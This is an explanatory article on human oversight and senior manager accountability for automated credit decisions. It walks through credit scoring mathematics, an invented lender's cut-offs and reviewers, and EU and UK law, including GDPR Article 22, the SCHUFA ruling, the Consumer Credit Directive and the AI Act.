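# Human oversight and senior management accountability for AI decisions in credit lending

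## How automated credit decisions are made and where people come in

In automated credit decision-making, lenders use statistical or AI models to approve, refuse and price loans, often with no person looking at the application. Lenders have handled credit cards and small personal loans this way for decades, and many now use similar models for mortgages and loans to small firms. Regulators and lawmakers generally want human oversight, meaning that people keep some control over these decisions. Financial regulators in some countries also want a named executive to answer for the decisions when they go wrong. Both are hard to do well, because a reviewer with a few minutes for each file may add little to the model's estimate, and the executive who answers for a model may not fully understand how it works.

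### From an application to a probability

The process starts with data, some of which the applicant supplies, such as income, employer and time at the current address. The lender buys much of the rest from a credit bureau, a company that gathers records of people's loans, repayments and court judgments. In the United States, each of the three national bureaus held records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts and about 225 million people by 2007, according to the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) by the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank.

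A credit model uses these data to estimate how likely the applicant is to fail to repay, which lenders call the probability of default, or PD. To build a traditional model, analysts collect a sample of past accounts and sort them into those that customers repaid and those that went bad. The Federal Reserve gives 1,500 bad accounts as the usual minimum. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual used by the FDIC, a US bank regulator, puts the normal minimum at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, though its text dates from 2007. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so analysts have to assume an answer, and the model's estimates for the kind of person a lender has always refused rest partly on guesswork.

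The analysts then look for the facts that best separate good accounts from bad. They may start with hundreds and typically keep eight to fifteen. US law bars race, sex, religion and marital status from the model. The usual statistical method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

ln((1 − PD) / PD) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as whether card balances exceed 90% of the limits, and each b is that fact's weight, estimated from past accounts. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. A PD of 3% means odds of about 32 to 1, and a PD of 8% means 11.5 to 1. Lenders usually rescale the result into points, which add up to a credit score.

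Credit scores rank borrowers well by risk. According to figures from FICO's developer, reproduced by the Federal Reserve, about 40% of new US accounts developed serious repayment problems when the customer scored below 520 on the widely used FICO scale, compared with less than 1% at 760 or above. But a score can rank borrowers well and still give the wrong probability of default. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a given score, while the bank's own customers produce five in 20. Lenders therefore have to calibrate a model by adjusting its output to match the default rates they observe. Someone independent of the model's designers should also validate it by testing it on accounts the designers did not use. Model risk management is the banks' term for approving, independently checking, monitoring and retiring models.

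### From a probability to a decision

The lender next needs a cut-off, the score or PD at which its system switches from approving to refusing. Some lenders use two cut-offs and send applications that fall between them, in the referral band, to a member of staff.

Tarn Bank, an invented lender, sells credit cards with limits of up to £5,000 and small-business loans of up to £500,000. Its system approves applications with a probability of default (PD) below 3%, refers those from 3% to 8% to a person, and refuses those above 8%. For referred applications, the system recommends approval up to 5.5% and refusal above that. If Tarn scaled its scores so that every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment, the referral band would be about 30 points wide.

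Tarn's arrangement follows a common pattern. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, lists four results of an automated process: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic approvals or refusals. Fixed rules also apply alongside the model, covering matters such as loan size, income and exceptions to the bank's policy, and an applicant with an excellent PD can still fail one of them.

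PD does not settle how much money is at stake. For that, banks calculate the expected loss, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the body that sets international bank standards, defines as:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will probably owe at the time of default, including credit not yet drawn. Loss given default is the share of that amount the bank will not recover. Suppose Tarn expects a customer who defaults on a card with a £5,000 limit to owe £4,500, and expects to lose 80% of that. On a business loan secured by property, it expects to lose 40%.

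| Application | PD | Loss given default | Exposure | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, clean record | 2% | 80% | £4,500 | £72 | Automatic approval |
| Card, missed payments | 6% | 80% | £4,500 | £216 | Referral |
| Card, default on file | 10% | 80% | £4,500 | £360 | Automatic refusal |
| Business loan | 6% | 40% | £500,000 | £12,000 | Referral |

Banks treat expected loss as an ordinary cost and recover it through the interest rate, which links the price to the cut-off. Suppose a Tarn card earns a margin of 7% of the balance, after funding and running costs, from each customer who pays. The bank breaks even where (1 − PD) × 7% equals PD × 80%, which gives a PD of 0.07 / 0.87, or about 8%. At a PD of 6%, Tarn can expect £296 of margin and £216 of loss, a gain of £80 before the cost of any manual review. At 10%, it can expect £284 of margin and £360 of loss, a net loss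 of £76.

A higher interest rate would raise the break-even point, but it would also make repayment harder and attract riskier borrowers. Managers therefore choose the cut-off by weighing growth, price and risk, and two lenders with the same model can reasonably choose different cut-offs. The Federal Reserve found no universal threshold for acceptable risk and no fixed link between a score and a price.

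### One application, three outcomes

A nurse applies to Tarn for a credit card with a £5,000 limit. She has a steady job, low balances and six years of on-time payments, and the model estimates her probability of default at 2%. The system approves the card and sets the rate within seconds, without anyone at the bank reading her application.

In a second version of the case, the nurse missed two payments last spring and her other cards are close to their limits, so her PD is 6%. The system recommends refusal and puts the case in a queue for an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications. The underwriter learns that the nurse missed the payments while on unpaid leave and is now back on full pay, neither of which was in the model's data. Approving the card would be an override, a decision by a person that departs from the model's recommendation.

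In a third version, the credit file shows a recent default, the PD is 10% and the system refuses the application. The default belongs to someone else with a similar name. Such mistakes can happen because bureaus use their own rules to match records to people, and lenders can send them incomplete or wrong names, addresses and identity numbers. No one at Tarn will notice the mistake unless the nurse complains, because the bank doesn't send applications with a PD above 8% to a reviewer.

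The £500,000 business loan in the table has the same 6% PD as the nurse's second application but more than fifty times the expected loss. Tarn deals with this through lending authority, the largest loan or risk that an employee or committee may approve. Its underwriters can approve business loans of up to £50,000 and its senior credit officer up to £250,000, while larger loans go to a credit committee. The OCC describes tiered limits like these without preferring a particular design. It says individual authority is quicker and makes clear who is accountable, while committees pool knowledge but can weaken accountability.

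### Where people can act

Underwriters exercise the most visible human judgement, but people influence Tarn's decisions at several other stages. Before launch, analysts choose the sample, the definition of a bad account and the facts the model may use. Managers set the cut-offs and the referral band. After launch, underwriters review referred cases and sometimes override the model, complaints staff hear appeals, and risk staff monitor how the loans perform. Someone must also have the power to switch the model off.

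Reviews, overrides and appeals are forms of case-level oversight, often called having a "human in the loop", in which a person reviews or decides an individual application. This appeals mainly because a person can use information the model lacks. In setting out the concerns about credit scoring, the Federal Reserve noted that loan officers sometimes give weight to an applicant's explanation of past trouble and may spot errors in a credit report that a scoring system would treat as correct. In some German banks, analysts review the applications that a traffic-light system marks yellow.

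Overrides can also cause problems. Staff may approve an applicant who fails the cut-off or refuse one who passes, and the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all. Overrides also make it harder for the bank to tell whether its model works. If underwriters approve only the most promising of the applicants who fail, the bank cannot use that group's repayment record to judge how the rest would have done. Frequent overrides can lead to unfair treatment as well. Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, warned in the 1990s that they create a risk that lenders will not apply their criteria uniformly, as the American Banker reported in *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*.

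System-level oversight, or having a "human on the loop", means that people design the model, set limits such as its cut-offs, monitor its results across many cases and can stop it. It affects far more applicants than a single review does. If Tarn lowers its upper cut-off from 8% to 7%, the outcome changes for every later applicant who falls between the two figures. But a person who watches averages will not see the nurse whose file wrongly shows a default. Enough successful appeals about mistaken identity might reveal the pattern, if the complaints staff tell the people who run the model.

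Monitoring is also slow because a lender learns that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying. Developers of general credit scores commonly measure performance over 18 to 24 months. Banks therefore look for earlier signs, such as by comparing the model's estimates with those from another source or checking whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original sample. When a model deteriorates, managers can build a new one, restrict lending to safer groups or move the cut-off. The FDIC calls moving the cut-off one of the most common adjustments and often the easiest.

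Switching the model off altogether is difficult. If Tarn received 2,000 card applications a day and employed only enough underwriters to review the 300 in its referral band, they could not review the rest. Tarn would have to fall back on an older model or stop selling cards.

### What is old and what is new

Before credit scoring, underwriters read every application and judged it from experience, sometimes using the lender's own rules. This was slow and expensive, and two underwriters could weigh the same facts differently. Large shops and finance companies in the United States began to use scoring in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s most of the biggest American banks and card issuers had adopted it, and it later spread to mortgages and small-business loans. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) described its use across all forms of retail credit. People continued to assess multimillion-pound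 loans to large companies, because these loans are few and their terms tend to be unique.

Most small lending decisions are made without a person, and recent AI is not the cause. Fintech Takes, an industry newsletter, attributes the practice to cost, because any meaningful amount of staff time would wipe out the profit on a small consumer loan. Tarn, for example, expects to gain £80 on a borderline card, and an hour of an underwriter's time could consume much of that.

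A traditional scorecard has a dozen or so inputs, and an employee can read down the list to see where an applicant lost points. Machine learning models can combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one may depend on the values of many others. They can pick up patterns that a scorecard misses, but it is harder for a reviewer to find out why an applicant scored badly. Adoption in credit is uneven. The Bank of England said in an April 2026 letter that AI adoption was moving into uses including credit risk assessment, while researchers in Germany found that banks there still relied mostly on fixed rules.

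Large language models can support the work around the credit model by reading payslips and accounts, summarising a file for the underwriter or drafting a reply to an appeal. AI agents can carry out a series of steps, such as contacting an employer to confirm an applicant's income and then updating the file. Fintech Takes expects agents to take over much of this checking and leave employees with exceptions and customer service, though its article draws heavily on Spinwheel, which sells this kind of data collection. If the forecast is right, people reviewing applications in the referral band will often read a machine-generated summary alongside the credit model's score, and an omission from the summary could mislead even a careful reviewer.

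AI use is growing quickly among British financial firms, although the surveys cover all uses of AI in finance, not only credit. The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It reached 86% in the 2026 edition, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. In the same survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

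Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the systems they bought. These figures are approximate because they were self-reported by about 100 firms in a survey, but they suggest that many executives are accountable for systems that their own staff did not build and do not know well.

### Why regulators began to name individuals

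A senior manager accountability regime requires a financial firm to assign each important area of its business to a named executive, whom the regulator can penalise personally for failures there. The British version, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), arose from anger that few senior bankers had faced consequences after the 2008 financial crisis and the scandals that followed. In July 2012, after the discovery that banks had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said in the UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013) that senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". *Personal Responsibility of Directors and Senior Managers of Banks* (2013), by the law firm Jones Day, reports that regulators had come to regard cases against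 individuals as "too difficult" because committees took decisions collectively and executives delegated widely. The FCA (2013), the UK's conduct regulator, summarised the Commission's finding that individuals had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions when things went wrong. The Commission proposed assigning the most important responsibilities to specific people. The Bank of England's *Response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* noted that these people would know of their responsibilities and formally accept them. Parliament legislated for the change, and the new regime, which places legal duties on named managers, took effect for banks in March 2016.

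## The view that applicants should be able to have a person decide

Supporters of case-level oversight believe anyone a machine refuses should be able to reach an employee who can review their file and change the decision. The nurse whom Tarn refused because of someone else's default needs an employee to accept that the default is not hers and approve the card. Putting a named executive in charge may lead a bank to run its models more carefully, but it does little for her. European and British law now give many borrowers a right to reach such an employee in some form.

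The argument starts with who loses when a bank wrongly refuses an applicant. Without the false default, the nurse's PD would be 2% and Tarn could expect to earn about £237 on her card, a very small sum for a bank that handles 2,000 applications a day. The nurse may lose much more, because other lenders buy the same record from the same bureau and are likely to refuse her too.

Tarn would also have difficulty noticing the mistake. It never sees how a refused applicant would have repaid, so wrongful refusals do not appear in the loan results that risk staff monitor. Often the applicant is the only person with both evidence of the mistake and a reason to present it.

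Models also can't account for facts that nobody collected, such as the unpaid leave that caused the nurse to miss payments in the second version of her case. Tarn could add a question about leave to its form, but people fall behind for too many reasons to list, while an underwriter can ask an applicant what happened.

Some supporters think an institution that refuses a person something important owes that person a chance to respond, even if the response doesn't change the decision. This reason would still apply if human reviewers were no more accurate than models, a question researchers have tested in experiments.

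Consumer groups also worry about discrimination. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a Brussels group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that EU plans to postpone AI rules could leave a person "denied a loan because of a biased AI model". Reviewing individual cases is a weaker safeguard against bias, because bias shows up across many decisions and a reviewer sees one file at a time.

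None of these arguments requires a person to read every application. A lender could have an underwriter decide before it refuses anyone, or it could refuse applicants automatically and offer a review afterwards. Lawmakers have used both methods.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

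An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these safeguards may include human intervention.

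Lenders mostly rely on the contract exception. A bank that receives thousands of small card applications a day can argue that it could not offer the product without automation, but it would find it harder to argue this for a few dozen business loans a month.

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a company that applies to Tarn for £500,000 has no rights under Article 22, although a sole trader does. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply if a person really takes part in the decision, so a lender has an incentive to place an employee in the process and say that the employee decided.

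### When a bureau's score is the decision

Lenders rarely work from their own data alone. If a credit bureau supplies a score and a bank acts on it, which of them made the automated decision? The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), answered that question in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit bureau involved.

A lender had refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court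 in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. In the SCHUFA case, the dispute was over whether a score could be a "decision" when another company refused the loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refusal of credit is significant enough, according to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law.

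The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its press release described the test as whether banks give the score a "determining role". The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. They could question the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duties under Article 22.

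Suppose a German lender refuses everyone whose bureau score falls below a fixed number. The bureau has then made an automated decision, and it needs one of the Article 22 exceptions. If the lender feeds the score into its own model alongside a dozen other facts, that model probably determines the result instead, and Article 22 applies to the lender. If an underwriter weighs the score against payslips and a conversation with the applicant, there may be no solely automated decision. The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so the cases in between depend on how often lenders depart from the score.

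The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22's "right not to be subject to" a decision as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, rather than only a right to object. The court left open whether a provision of German law gave SCHUFA a valid exemption and, according to the law firm Michalsons, sent that question back to the court in Wiesbaden. British courts need not follow the judgment, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU.

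### Human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive

EU lawmakers wrote a more specific right into Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which covers most personal loans and cards of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

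Article 18(8) of the directive gives consumers a right to human intervention by the lender. According to the text reproduced by LawPlayer, a legal database, they can obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

This right applies wherever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, while Article 22 applies only where the decision rests solely on it. Human involvement can therefore take a decision outside Article 22, but it does not remove the right under the directive. Even if an underwriter studies the file, rather than an employee just confirming the model's result, the right still applies because a model was involved. The European Parliament's summary likewise describes the right as available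 whenever automated processing forms part of the assessment.

The directive does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the first decision. It does prohibit a lender from later cancelling a loan or worsening its terms because the lender assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

### The British rules since February 2026

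Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

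Tarn therefore no longer needs a contract, a law or the applicant's consent to refuse someone automatically. Tight restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A lender that used applicants' medical histories in its model would need explicit consent or another narrow justification.

For every other significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C requires the lender to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their probability of default. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval,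 declaring what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) names the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a decision with a significant effect. It also describes a bank whose system raises customers' credit limits in real time, where no one reviews a case unless the customer challenges it. The ICO considers this decision solely automated, because a review that might happen later does not count as taking part in the decision.

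The draft may leave lenders a loophole. It counts a system as making a "decision" only when the system evaluates someone, not when it applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. Tarn's refusal of an applicant with a PD of 10% clearly involves an evaluation, but a lender could argue that an automatic refusal of everyone below a minimum income does not. If that argument succeeded, an applicant whose income Tarn had recorded wrongly might have no right to a review under these articles.

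A second part of the draft, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the lender is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply. Human intervention happens after an automated decision, when the affected person asks someone to review it. The lender must respond without undue delay and within one month, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests.

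The details may still change. The ICO's *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" as the planned publication date for the final guidance, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The firm also stresses that these duties fall on the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people, so a lender cannot pass them to the company that sold it the model.

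### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give rights to the applicant, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple scorecard built by logistic regression, because its definition of an AI system depends on a capacity to infer how to produce an output.

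Article 14 of the Act requires a provider, meaning a company that develops a system or has one developed under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies, according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system, according to the text published by activeMind.legal.

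The same article requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough. People over-rely on machines partly because of how the lender arranges their work, which the provider does not control. If a lender gives reviewers one minute for each case, for example, an on-screen warning will not help them.

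Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A lender must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also monitor the system and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

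These articles do not entitle an applicant to have a person decide. Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the system in a given case, but a lender might comply with a small team that monitors results and rarely reviews individual applications. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for credit, so an applicant's claim to a human decision in the EU still rests on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

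The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date.

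The regulation also kept an exemption that could matter more than the delay. A system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. A German bank could launch a credit model in the autumn of 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, run it for years free of the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Moving the cut-off would probably not count as a significant change, while replacing a scorecard with a machine learning model probably would. It is less clear how regulators would treat routinely rebuilding a model on newer data.

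### What makes human involvement meaningful

The various laws raise similar questions about the reviewer. The ICO's draft has the most detailed criteria, which closely match the qualities that Article 26 requires of overseers.

The reviewer must have discretion to change the result. Formal permission may not be enough. In 2019 the ICO said reviewers should also be confident that their employer will not penalise them for overriding the system, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019).

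To be competent, the reviewer needs training in the system's logic, limitations and risks. For a credit model, that includes knowing which facts are missing from its inputs and how credit bureaus can attach a record to the wrong person.

The reviewer must consider the data behind the decision. When an applicant asks for a review, the ICO expects the reviewer to have the original facts as well as anything the applicant adds. A language model's summary alone would not meet that standard.

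Neither the ICO nor EU law sets a minimum review time. The other criteria still require reviewers to have enough time, since they must read a credit file before they can weigh it.

A person's review counts as involvement only if it happens before the lender puts the decision into effect. The ICO says that designing the system does not qualify, because it happens long before anyone applies for credit. The managers who set Tarn's cut-offs are therefore not involved in the nurse's refusal in the legal sense, however much they influence it.

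The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria in every case. Checking a sample of files is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

Suppose three reviewers work at Tarn. Maya, an underwriter, handles applications in the referral band. Ruth hears appeals from applicants whom the system has refused. Daniel has a new job confirming refusals, which he does at a rate of 60 an hour. Tarn has decided that a person should confirm every refusal where the probability of default (PD) is above 8%, so that it can tell applicants that no machine refused them.

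| | Maya (referrals) | Daniel (refusals) | Ruth (appeals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve or refuse | Needs a manager's consent to approve | Can reverse a refusal |
| Competence | Trained on the model and its limits | Trained to use the screen | Trained on the model and its limits |
| Information | Application, credit file, applicant's answers | PD and recommendation | Application, credit file, applicant's evidence |
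| Time per case | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| Timing | Before the decision | Before the decision | After the refusal |

Maya's involvement is meaningful because she can ask the nurse about the missed payments and approve the card against the system's recommendation. She should record what she considered. If she agrees with the model in 95% of cases, that alone is weak evidence of a cursory review, because a good model will often be right. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the case.

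Daniel's involvement is not meaningful, although he acts before the decision takes effect and could in theory object. When the nurse's file arrives with someone else's default on it, he sees a PD of 10% and a recommendation to refuse. Nothing on his screen shows that the record is wrong, and he would have to interrupt his manager to approve the application. The ICO has described the same situation in recruitment, where a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate after an automated process gives the candidate a low score, and it does not regard the click as meaningful involvement.

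Staffing costs explain why a bank might want Daniel's work to count as having a person decide. If Tarn refused 400 applications a day above the 8% cut-off, Daniel could confirm them all in under seven hours. At Maya's pace, the same work would take 133 hours and require 19 employees.

Tarn can legally employ Daniel, but the law treats his cases as solely automated. In Britain, Tarn must therefore provide all the safeguards in Article 22C, and in the EU it would also need an exception under Article 22. Tarn would break the law if it assumed that his clicks were enough and gave refused applicants no explanation and no appeal. The maximum fine in Britain is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Tarn would do better to drop the confirmations, admit that these refusals are automated and spend the money on Ruth's team.

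Ruth satisfies every criterion except timing. Her work cannot make the original refusal a human decision, but it counts as human intervention under the law. She can compare the nurse's date of birth and past addresses with the record of the default, see that the default belongs to someone else and approve the card. If Tarn allowed her only to pass a recommendation to the department that runs the model, she would lack authority and the safeguard would fail.

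### Whether a right on request protects enough people

Critics of this approach point out that Ruth helps only the people who contact her. An applicant has to know a machine decided, suspect it was wrong, and have the time and confidence to complain. Suppose Tarn automatically refuses 2,000 people in a week, 40 of them because of errors in their files, and one in ten of those 40 asks for a review. Even if Ruth decides all four cases correctly, the other 36 people remain wrongly refused, and they may well include those least used to arguing with a bank.

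Defenders can reply that the proportion who ask depends partly on the lender. The ICO's draft requires a lender, when it delivers the result, to explain the particular decision and tell the applicant how to challenge it. For a loan, the explanation might include the data the system used, the period they covered and the risk factors it identified. If Tarn tells the nurse that a recent default led to the refusal, she knows at once that something is wrong, but she has little reason to appeal if it tells her only that she did not meet its lending criteria. The CJEU strengthened applicants' access to explanations in a 2025 case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

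Successful appeals can also help people who never made one. The ICO says lenders should monitor the outcomes of reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. If Ruth finds four cases of mistaken identity in a week, Tarn can ask the bureau how it matched the records and then check its other refusals for the same fault. But the draft does not explicitly require lenders to reopen past refusals, so the other 36 applicants depend on Tarn being willing to look for them.

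In the EU, Article 22 also protects applicants who do nothing. The SCHUFA ruling treats it as a prohibition, so a lender must have a valid exception before it automates any refusal, and a regulator can act without waiting for an applicant to object. Britain gave up most of that protection in February 2026. Lenders there must still offer safeguards to every applicant, but a person looks at the case only if the applicant asks.

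A lender could reduce the problem by sending some refusals to an underwriter without waiting for an appeal. Tarn might refer any case where a single record, such as a default that appeared last month, moves an otherwise good applicant above the cut-off. Maya would then see the nurse's third application before the refusal went out. This would cost far less than reviewing all 400 daily refusals, although it would miss errors that nobody had thought to look for.

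The objection is strongest where lenders do not realise that the rules apply to them. ICO research on recruitment, which Arnold & Porter describe, found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates, and that several did not know or acknowledge that they were doing so. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. If a lender wrongly believes that a person made the decision, the applicant may never hear about the right to a review.

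Enforcement could make up for some of this, but credit is not among the ICO's stated AI priorities, which are foundation models, automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and police use of facial recognition. Action against a lender is therefore more likely to start with a complaint. In June 2026 critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). A refused borrower in Britain can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

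## The view that human attention should rise with the size and risk of the loan

Supporters of tiered review think a bank should spend its staff's time where a mistake would cost the most. The system would decide small, standard applications alone, an underwriter would take the borderline ones, and senior staff or a committee would handle large or unusual loans. Maya would still read the files in Tarn's referral band and a committee would still debate the £500,000 business loan, but Tarn would not hire 19 people to reread every refused card application.

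Many lenders hold this view. ESBG, which represents European savings banks, urged regulators to match procedures to the "nature, scale, complexity and riskiness of the loan" and to relax them for less risky decisions, such as those in retail banking. McKinsey's *The lending revolution* describes banks that automate low-risk renewals of companies' credit lines so that approvers can concentrate on complex deals. Cost is a large part of the argument. The Philadelphia Fed's *Online lenders disrupt small business lending* includes a chart, based on a 2013 survey, with a heading to the effect that firms want small loans that are unprofitable for banks. If underwriters had to review every small loan, banks would probably offer fewer or charge more.

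### Limits on who may approve a loan

Tarn's lending authority limits are already a tiered system. Business loans above £50,000 go to the senior credit officer, and those above £250,000 go to the credit committee. The limits cap the damage that one employee can do through bad judgement or dishonesty. BCFSA, British Columbia's financial regulator, found that many credit unions let the staff who bring in loans also approve them. Its *Delegated Lending Authority Guideline* aims to reduce the conflicts of interest, errors and fraud that can follow. If a salesperson earns a bonus on each loan, a £50,000 limit ensures that someone without that bonus reads the file for any larger loan.

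The limit can also depend on the borrower. SAMA's *Delegation of Authority*, a Saudi central bank rule, lets banks tie an employee's authority to the borrower's risk rating. Tarn's senior credit officer might then approve up to £250,000 for a company with a 1% probability of default, but only £100,000 for one with a 5% probability.

Limits on single loans are easy to evade. A company that wants £90,000 could apply for two loans of £45,000, and an owner with three companies could borrow through each of them. Tarn has to add up everything it lends to connected borrowers before it knows who may approve the next loan.

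### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

The *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* put people and models in the same hierarchy. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, issued them in 2020, and they have applied to new loans since 30 June 2021. They tell each bank to set out the powers and limits of everyone who approves loans "and of any automated models", according to the text in *Credit Decision Making* in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work. In effect, the model has its own lending authority. A bank like Tarn might let its system approve cards of up to £5,000 but not business loans, however low the PD.

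Before a bank delegates authority to an employee, it should consider the size and complexity of the loans and the type and risk of the borrowers. The employee needs matching training and seniority. The guidelines also mention limits on how long the delegated powers last and how large an approval may be. *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* objected to a proposed limit on the number of loans an employee could approve, arguing that the number just reflects the volume of business and that a limit would delay customers. That is a reasonable point about corporate loans, but the number of cases matters a great deal in Daniel's job, where it leaves him one minute for each.

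The EBA accepts automated decisions on small loans. Lenders had complained that the draft suited large companies, and pointed out that small consumer loans relied heavily on automated tools. The EBA responded by separating small firms from medium-sized and large ones, and it confirmed that banks may use scorecards and similar models for small loans if they govern the models properly. Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* reproduces the conditions, which include checks for bias, regular tests of the model's predictions against results, and procedures for overriding the model and escalating a case.

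Some banks also wanted to assess low-risk borrowers in less depth. The EBA refused, because a bank has to assess a borrower before it can know the risk is low. But it accepted that the risk could affect how closely a bank monitors the loan afterwards.

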